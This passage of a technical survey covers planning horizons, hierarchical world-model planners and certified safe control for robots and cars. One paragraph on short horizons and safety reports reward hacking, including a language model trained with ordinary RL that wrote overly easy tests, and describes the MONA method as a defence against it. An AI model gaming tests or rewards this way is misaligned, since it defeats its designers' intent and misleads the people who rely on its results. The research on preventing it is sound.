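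Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, object that the earlier bounds ignore the structure of the problem. Their bound shows that a short horizon loses little performance if actions barely affect which state comes next, or if all states have similar values. Product recommendation may come close to the first case when one recommendation does not affect the outcome of the next. A car approaching a wall is the opposite case, because braking determines whether it stops or crashes. They also argue that short horizons can be particularly useful when the agent cannot observe the whole state. Calculating their bound requires the true model, so, like the earlier one, it is mainly a guide.

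### Changing only the horizon

Experiments that keep a trained model fixed and vary only the planning horizon give mixed results. *HaM-World* reports one such experiment on four simulated tasks. Its planner uses CEM with a learned value at the end of each plan, and normally plans six steps ahead.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
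| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Running (a two-legged "cheetah") | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

The gains from looking more than six steps ahead are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the exact peaks are uncertain. But the 86 per cent fall on the finger task is far too large to be due to chance.

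Prediction error explains only part of this pattern. The pole task had the lowest error at 20 steps and was the only one on which 20 steps beat six. But the reaching task had a higher error than the finger task, yet lost only 16 per cent of its return. The planner also drew the same number of candidates at every horizon, although a 20-step plan has more than three times as many inputs as a six-step plan. Weaker search may therefore have caused some of the decline. Running the same test with a perfect simulator would separate the two causes.

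In *ProWorld* (2026), a simulated robot arm with a fixed planning budget was most successful at moving a cube when it planned five steps ahead. It succeeded in 66 per cent of trials with a three-step horizon, 78 per cent with five steps, 74 per cent with ten, 68 per cent with 15 and 60 per cent with 20. In *UniJEPA* (2026), success rose from 68.4 per cent with two steps to 75.8 per cent with five, then levelled off, with only a slight further gain at ten.

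Alrasheed and colleagues found that lengthening plans from five steps to thirty raised success on their 16 robot-arm tasks from 30 to 52 per cent. Success was still 47 per cent when they gave the thirty-step planner fewer candidates so that both planners used the same amount of computation. They had trained the model to predict only five steps ahead, yet its thirty-step predictions ranked an expert's actions above most alternatives.

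Prediction errors must have grown in this experiment too, but a longer horizon could help the five-step planner more, because it scored plans by their distance from a goal that was usually well beyond its horizon. *HaM-World*'s planner already had a learned estimate of what would happen after the plan ended, which left less truncation error for a longer horizon to remove. This probably explains much of the difference, though the two studies also used different tasks and models.

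### Studies that change more than the horizon

In some studies that appear to show that long horizons do harm, the planner or model also changes with the horizon. In *LeFlow* (2026), success on the block-pushing task fell from 94 per cent at five steps to 32 per cent at ten and 6 per cent at twenty. But each horizon had a separately trained planner, and the longer plans were harder to learn. Younger also trained a different model for each horizon, using sequences one step longer than the plans it would make.

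*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) varied how many steps a model predicted during training. Success on goals 100 steps away was 32 per cent when the model was trained to predict one step, 69 per cent with five and 37 per cent with ten. This suggests that training on very long predictions can reduce success, but it doesn't show how far ahead a given model should plan.

Moving the goal further away makes the task harder, so it is not a test of the planning horizon either. *JointGV* (2026) tested a fixed model, DINO-WM, at two goal distances. It reached nearly all goals 25 steps away but only 5 of 50 goals 50 steps away. Correcting the model's predictions raised this to 8 or 9, so prediction error accounts for some of the failures at the longer distance.

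A similar comparison can make an accurate model look bad. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of LeWM on the two-room task. For goals 25 steps away, success rose from 78 to 94 per cent as one-step prediction error fell, but for goals 100 steps away, the most accurate version did not succeed most often. Singh traced this to the distance score described earlier. With a better score, the most accurate version also did best on the distant goals.

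### Short horizons and safety

A model may be reliable for less time than a system needs to avoid harm. If the car's model is accurate for only two seconds, a four-second plan may contain serious errors, but a two-second plan does not cover the four seconds the car needs to stop. The designer can keep the short plan and require it to end in a state from which the car can still stop, or use a coarser model that predicts further ahead. The first option requires a reliable estimate of the car's braking, but not an accurate prediction of the whole drive.

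In some cases designers shorten the horizon to make an agent safer. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend, and some hacks take several steps, such as disabling a sensor to collect undeserved reward later. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed preventing these multi-step hacks with myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). It trains the agent on the immediate result of each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a later hack unless the overseer approves of the first step. In one test, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were too easy, while MONA did not. However, MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and the agent cannot learn good long-term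 strategies if the overseer fails to see the value of their early steps. This is consistent with the braking argument, because the overseer's approval supplies the missing foresight, much as a terminal cost does, and the agent can still act unsafely if the overseer does not foresee a danger.

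## Planning at several time scales

A short planning window keeps prediction errors small, but it may end before any benefit or danger appears. Hierarchical planning covers a long task with several short searches. A coarse planner looks far ahead in large steps and chooses a series of intermediate states, called subgoals. A fine planner then searches for the individual actions that reach the first subgoal. Both replan as the system moves.

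Suppose a robot with two inputs has to plan 100 steps. A single search must choose 200 numbers, and each candidate plan takes 100 successive model predictions. A coarse planner could instead treat the task as ten moves of ten steps, with four numbers describing each move. It would then choose 40 numbers and make ten predictions per candidate. A fine planner would choose the 20 numbers for the first ten steps.

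The subgoal takes the place of a terminal cost. The fine planner scores its plans by their distance from the subgoal, which is its only information about the rest of the task. This works if the subgoal lies on a good route and the fine planner can get there.

### How HWM plans

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) applies the idea to world models that work from camera images. Its method, HWM, learns from recorded movements without any rewards. It has four parts:

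1. An encoder turns each image into a latent state $z$. Both planners use the same latent space, so the fine planner can aim directly at a state that the coarse model predicts.
2. A fine model $F_1$ predicts the next latent state from one action.
3. An action encoder compresses a whole chunk of actions into a few numbers, called a macro-action $m$.
4. A coarse model $F_2$ predicts the latent state at the end of a chunk from its macro-action.

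To plan, HWM encodes the current image as $z_1$ and the goal image as $z_g$. The coarse planner uses CEM or MPPI to search for $H$ macro-actions whose predicted end is closest to the goal:

$$\min_{m_1, \dots, m_H} \lVert F_2(z_1; m_1, \dots, m_H) - z_g \rVert_1.$$

The state that $F_2$ predicts after the first macro-action becomes the subgoal $\tilde z$. The fine planner then searches for $h$ ordinary actions that reach it:

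$$\min_{a_1, \dots, a_h} \lVert F_1(z_1; a_1, \dots, a_h) - \tilde z \rVert_1.$$

The robot executes the first action or first few actions and takes a new image, then both planners start again. In the CEM version, the coarse planner also discards extreme macro-actions, keeping each number within the middle 96 per cent of the values seen in training.

### Fetching a cup before moving it

Picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere is difficult for a planner that scores plans by distance from the goal. Suppose the gripper starts where the cup has to go, and the cup is 30 centimetres away. The score adds the distances of the gripper and the cup from their final positions, so it starts at 30. It rises to 60 as the gripper moves to the cup, because the gripper is then also 30 centimetres from its final position. The score falls only when the gripper carries the cup back.

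If the gripper moves 5 centimetres per step, fetching the cup scores the same as staying still after nine steps and better from the tenth step onwards. A planner that looks only eight steps ahead therefore leaves the gripper where it is. Adding a subgoal at the cup fixes this, because every step towards the cup then improves the score.

On a real robot arm, HWM placed a cup correctly in 70 per cent of trials and a box in 60 per cent, with 50 trials for each object. The same fine model without a coarse planner never succeeded. Opening and closing drawers succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with the coarse planner and 30 per cent without it.

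The single-level planner succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with either object when the researchers gave it a picture of the grasp as an intermediate goal. Its model was therefore good enough for the task, but the planner needed to be given a subgoal. HWM also reached 80 per cent with these hand-made subgoals, which was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than with its own.

### Longer tasks with less computation

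In simulation, the advantage grew with the distance to the goal. The table gives success rates for pushing a T-shaped block.

| Distance to the goal | Single-level planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| 75 steps | 17% | 61% |

HWM's gain does not come from the extra parameters it has by containing two models. A single-level model with slightly more parameters than HWM succeeded in 35 per cent of trials at 50 steps and 15 per cent at 75. HWM also needed as little as a third of the single-level planner's computation per plan to reach the same success rate. It did better in the hardest mazes too, succeeding 83 per cent of the time, but the size of this gain is uncertain because the paper gives both 44 and 63 per cent for the single-level planner.

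Part of the benefit comes from making fewer successive predictions, which limits the build-up of error. Predicting two seconds of the robot arm's motion takes up to 16 steps with the fine model and one with the coarse model. The fine model was more accurate up to 1 second ahead and the coarse model from 1.5 seconds onwards, so each model predicts over the range where it is more accurate.

Compressing the actions also matters. In the hardest mazes, success fell from 83 to 37 per cent when the coarse planner searched over uncompressed chunks of actions. On the robot arm, macro-actions of four numbers worked best. With fewer numbers, the coarse planner often found no valid plan. With more, its plans were usually valid but included subgoals that the fine planner could reach only by first moving away from them, which left the fine planner with a smaller version of the original problem.

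### Subgoals the fine planner cannot reach

Caselli and colleagues added a coarse level of the same kind to LeWM, keeping the original model as the fine planner. The resulting planner, Hi-LeWM, did worse than LeWM alone, with success falling from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent when the T-shaped block was 50 steps from its goal. The same fine planner succeeded in 73.3 per cent of episodes when its subgoals were true future states from a recording, so the fault lay mainly in the subgoals that the coarse planner chose.

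They then compared predictions for two successive subgoals with the recorded states. The table gives the squared errors.

| Source of the macro-actions | Error at the first subgoal | Error at the second subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Coarse planner's search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search found macro-actions that seemed to lead almost exactly to the goal, but the first subgoal was far from the recorded path. Because the coarse planner scores only the end of its plan, a sequence can score well even if its first predicted state, the only part the fine planner uses, is impossible. A large error at the first subgoal could also mean that the planner had found another good route, but the decoded images of these subgoals were blurred and the robot rarely reached them.

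Restricting the search to macro-actions similar to those in the training data raised success to 48.7 per cent, still below LeWM alone. When the planner also chose all its subgoals at the start and followed them in order, success rose to 64.0 per cent, above LeWM. For goals 75 steps away, however, this approach reached only 22.0 per cent, compared with 32.7 per cent when the planner chose new subgoals along the way and 18.0 per cent for LeWM alone. Fixing the subgoals avoids disruption from repeated changes of plan, but the planner cannot correct a bad subgoal later.

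Hi-LeWM's failure shows that a coarse planner can make a working fine planner worse. It is not evidence against hierarchy in general, because HWM had much better results with a larger model.

### Searching only among nearby states

One remedy is a coarse model that generates only states the system can reach soon. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples. Given the current state and a noise vector, the model, ID-WM, generates a state the system could reach within a fixed number of steps. The coarse planner searches over noise vectors instead of macro-actions. A separate fine planner then finds the actions.

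The optimiser can still exploit errors in the diffusion model. Unusual noise may produce an impossible jump, which Zhou and colleagues call a wormhole. The planner therefore penalises noise values far outside the normal range.

They tested ID-WM on the block-pushing task from images, using the single-level planner DINO-WM as its fine planner.

| Goal | DINO-WM | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps away | 84% | 96% | 90% |
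| 50 steps away | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps away | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 2% | 26% |

ID-WM did best on the distant goals here, but HWM's own paper reports 78 per cent at 50 steps and 61 per cent at 75, higher than ID-WM's results. The papers used different training data, so it is unclear how much better ID-WM is. The diffusion model makes planning slower.

### A different representation at each level

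A subgoal can also be hard to reach because it specifies too much. When a four-legged robot crosses a maze, the exact position of each leg along the way does not matter. HWM's subgoals still include such details because both levels share one latent space.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. Each upper level takes every second state of the level below as input and learns to predict the next one. This training favours information that stays predictable over longer periods. In the maze, the upper levels kept the robot's position and lost much of the detail about its body. The fine planner converts its predictions to the upper level's representation before comparing them with a subgoal, so any leg position is acceptable if the robot is in the right place.

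A single-level planner succeeded in 18 per cent of the maze trials. H-JEPA succeeded in 39 per cent with two levels, 73 per cent with three and 63 per cent with four. At three levels, it succeeded almost twice as often as a version of HWM trained on the same data with the same settings. Scoring single-level plans in an upper level's latent space, which gives a better measure of distance, raised success only to between 21 and 31 per cent, so most of the gain also required planning at several levels.

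The separate representations helped less on block-pushing and a simpler navigation task, where H-JEPA and HWM performed similarly. On block-pushing, both did worse with three levels than with two, probably because the short recordings left too little data to train the top level. The test with real robot data only compared planned paths with those of human operators, and no robot carried out the plans.

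### Predicting where the fine planner will end up

RS-JEPA, a planner by He and colleagues, addresses unreachable subgoals. Its upper levels use a self-model, which predicts where the planner below will end up if it tries to reach a given subgoal, rather than predicting how the world will change after a macro-action. If the subgoal is behind an obstacle that the lower planner cannot get round, the self-model should predict that the robot will stop in front of the obstacle, so a plan that relies on that subgoal scores badly.

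The self-model first trains on demonstrations, in which every later state counts as a subgoal that the robot reached, so it learns to predict that the robot will reach every subgoal. The predicted end of a plan is then always its last subgoal, and the coarse planner can get a perfect score by choosing the final goal as its only subgoal. The upper levels then pass the final goal straight down, and the hierarchy behaves like a single-level planner.

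Practice corrects this because the self-model learns from where the robot's attempts at tasks actually end. Training also treats each end state as if it had been the subgoal, so failed attempts still provide examples of states that the planner can reach.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. All the planners had the same number of practice episodes, about 10,000 for each group of tasks, except where the table notes that a planner used practice differently.

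| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Single level | 11.6% |
| HWM | 20.3% |
| Metro-WM, which reuses images from past experience as subgoals | 37.2% |
| RS-JEPA before practice | 11.5% |
| RS-JEPA with a world model in place of the self-model | 27.4% |
| RS-JEPA trained on imagined outcomes of its attempts | 31.3% |
| RS-JEPA | 50.7% |
| Same fine planner with subgoals from demonstrations | 61.2% |

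Before practice, the hierarchy did no better than a single level, as expected from the argument above. The version with a world model instead of a self-model did 23 points worse with the same amount of practice, so most of that gap is due to the self-model. Training on imagined outcomes also gave much worse results, because the planner tends to select actions whose results the fine model overestimates, and real attempts reveal those errors.

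He et al. define a planner's reach as the greatest distance to a goal at which it still succeeds half the time. It was 179 steps for RS-JEPA and 32 for the single-level planner. Practice also raised RS-JEPA's successes with the blocked drawer, described earlier, from 3 to 12 in 20 trials. The single-level planner succeeded 3 times, and HWM succeeded only 4 times because it kept pulling the drawer against the cup.

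### How reach grows with the number of levels

He and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, reach grows exponentially with the number of levels while computation grows only linearly. Suppose the fine planner looks $H$ steps ahead and each of $K$ upper levels can use up to $M$ subgoals. The hierarchy then reaches every goal within

$$H M^K$$

steps. The proof adds one level at a time:

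1. The fine planner can reach any goal within $H$ steps.
2. Suppose the planner at some level can reach any goal within $r$ steps. For a goal up to $Mr$ steps away, the level above can place up to $M$ subgoals along a shortest path, no more than $r$ steps apart.
3. The planner below can reach each of them in turn, and the self-model correctly predicts this. A perfect search therefore finds a plan that reaches the goal, so the level above has a reach of $Mr$ steps.

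Each upper level tests $N$ candidate plans of $M$ subgoals in each of $I$ rounds. If the fine planner uses $N_0$ candidates and $I_0$ rounds, one decision takes at most $KNIM + N_0 I_0 H$ model evaluations. The table applies the formulas to the experimental settings, which are $H = 8$, $M = 3$, 64 candidates at each upper level, 48 for the fine planner, and three rounds at every level. The last column assumes a single-level planner that searches the whole distance with 48 candidates and three rounds.

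| Upper levels | Reach in theory | Evaluations with the hierarchy | Evaluations with a single level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 steps | 1,152 | 1,152 |
| 1 | 24 steps | 1,728 | 3,456 |
| 2 | 72 steps | 2,304 | 10,368 |
| 3 | 216 steps | 2,880 | 31,104 |

The theorem assumes a deterministic system, a perfect fine model, searches that always find the best plan, and a self-model that makes no mistakes. The claim about computation also assumes that the same search budget is enough at every level. In the experiments, each extra level multiplied the reach by about 1.9 instead of 3. The gains were smaller at higher levels because the planner missed more subgoals on longer routes.

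### Is a reachable subgoal safe?

The tests of HWM, Hi-LeWM, ID-WM, H-JEPA and RS-JEPA measured how often the planner reached its goal or how closely its plan followed an expert's, but not how often it broke a safety constraint. A subgoal can be reachable but non-viable. Suppose a coarse planner sets a subgoal for the car from the earlier sections to be 35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. The fine planner can reach this subgoal, and a perfect self-model would predict that it can, but the car needs 40 metres to stop, so it will crash.

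A hierarchy could avoid dangerous subgoals by requiring every subgoal to lie in a control-invariant set. The coarse representation would then have to include whatever determines whether the system can stay safe. H-JEPA's upper levels drop rapidly changing details, which helps in a maze. But if they also dropped a car's speed, they could not distinguish a car parked 35 metres from a wall from one at the same distance that is about to crash. A self-model trained on real attempts can learn that a subgoal is dangerous only after the robot has tried to reach one like it.

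Zhang, Jiang and Chen (2026) counted collisions in *SaferPath*, which plans at two levels. The upper level is an existing neural network that proposes a path from camera images. The lower level estimates from the image where the robot can drive, then stretches or shrinks the path until the robot's full width fits in the free space. A model predictive controller follows the adjusted path. If the robot finds no safe path, it stops and turns until it does.

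In simulated narrow corridors, the network ViNT on its own never reached the goal and averaged 4.04 collisions per trial. With the lower level added, it succeeded in 80 per cent of 50 trials and averaged 0.16 collisions per trial, or eight in total. Without the emergency stop, the average rose to 1.14. The method has no safety proof, and the robot may hit obstacles outside the camera's view.

### Leaving room for tracking errors

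Control theorists have proved that some hierarchies satisfy their constraints. A common method is to bound how far the real system can stray from the coarse plan and keep the plan at least that far from every constraint. If a robot stays within 0.3 metres of the planned path, for example, the coarse planner must keep the path 0.3 metres further from the walls than the robot itself needs to be.

Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, learn such a bound together with the controller that follows the plan. Let $e$ be the tracking error, the difference between the real state and the planned one. They look for a function $V(e)$ that is zero when there is no error, positive otherwise, and satisfies

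$$V(e) \ge 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{dV}{dt} < 0$$

for every input the coarse planner may choose and every disturbance within known limits. An error that starts with $V(e) \le 1$ can never grow past that limit, because $V$ would have to rise where the condition forces it to fall. The coarse planner then uses only states around which every error of this size is safe.

Neural networks represent both $V$ and the tracking controller. After each round of training, an SMT solver (a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can hold at once) searches for a combination of error, input and disturbance that violates the condition. Any counterexample is added to the training data. If the solver finds none, the bound holds throughout the range it searched, up to the solver's numerical precision. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025) also presents a method for designing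 the tracking controller and the tighter planning constraints together, with guaranteed tracking precision for linear systems.

This approach can also remove the danger of a short horizon. Suppose the coarse model treats the car as a point that can stop instantly. If the obstacles stay still, the point can stay where it is, so every legal plan can continue forever. The car's momentum appears in the tracking error instead. A controller that keeps the car level with the point at 20 m/s needs a margin of at least 40 metres, because the car travels that far after the point stops. The same margin applies when the car moves slowly, which rules out many safe plans. Limiting the planned speed to 10 m/s reduces the stopping distance to 10 metres.

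If the coarse model has momentum of its own, the coarse planner can enter a state from which it has no legal plan, even when the tracking error is bounded. The planner therefore still needs a suitable terminal set or a long enough horizon.

### Asking the lower controller whether it can follow

A fixed margin has to allow for the worst case everywhere. Berkel, Wabersich and colleagues (2025), in *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions*, instead check each proposed path against the lower controller. That controller uses MPC with soft constraints. For a state $x$ and a proposed path $r$, they define

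$$h^*(x, r) = \text{the smallest total slack with which the lower controller can carry out } r.$$

$h^*$ is zero if the lower controller can follow the path closely enough without breaking any constraint, and positive if it cannot. The upper planner adds a multiple of $h^*$ to its cost, so it tends to choose paths that the lower controller can follow. The function $h^*$ resembles RS-JEPA's self-model, but predicts constraint violations instead of where the planner will end up.

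Berkel and colleagues prove that if $h^*$ is zero for a path covering the whole task, the lower controller has a solution that violates no constraints at every later step, because the rest of its previous solution still satisfies them. The proof assumes an exact lower-level model and no disturbances. A penalty in the upper planner's objective encourages $h^*$ to be zero but does not guarantee that it is exactly zero, as the proof requires.

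This argument holds only if the path covers the whole task. If the car is 35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, $h^*$ is zero for a two-second path with full braking, even though a crash is certain. An upper planner that works over a moving window therefore also needs a condition on where each path ends.

Computing $h^*$ means solving the lower controller's planning problem for every path under consideration, which is usually too slow. Berkel and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate it. The network also lets one company supply the lower controller without revealing its model to the company that builds the planner. But the proof applies to the exact function, and if the network wrongly outputs zero, the planner can accept a path that the lower controller cannot follow safely.
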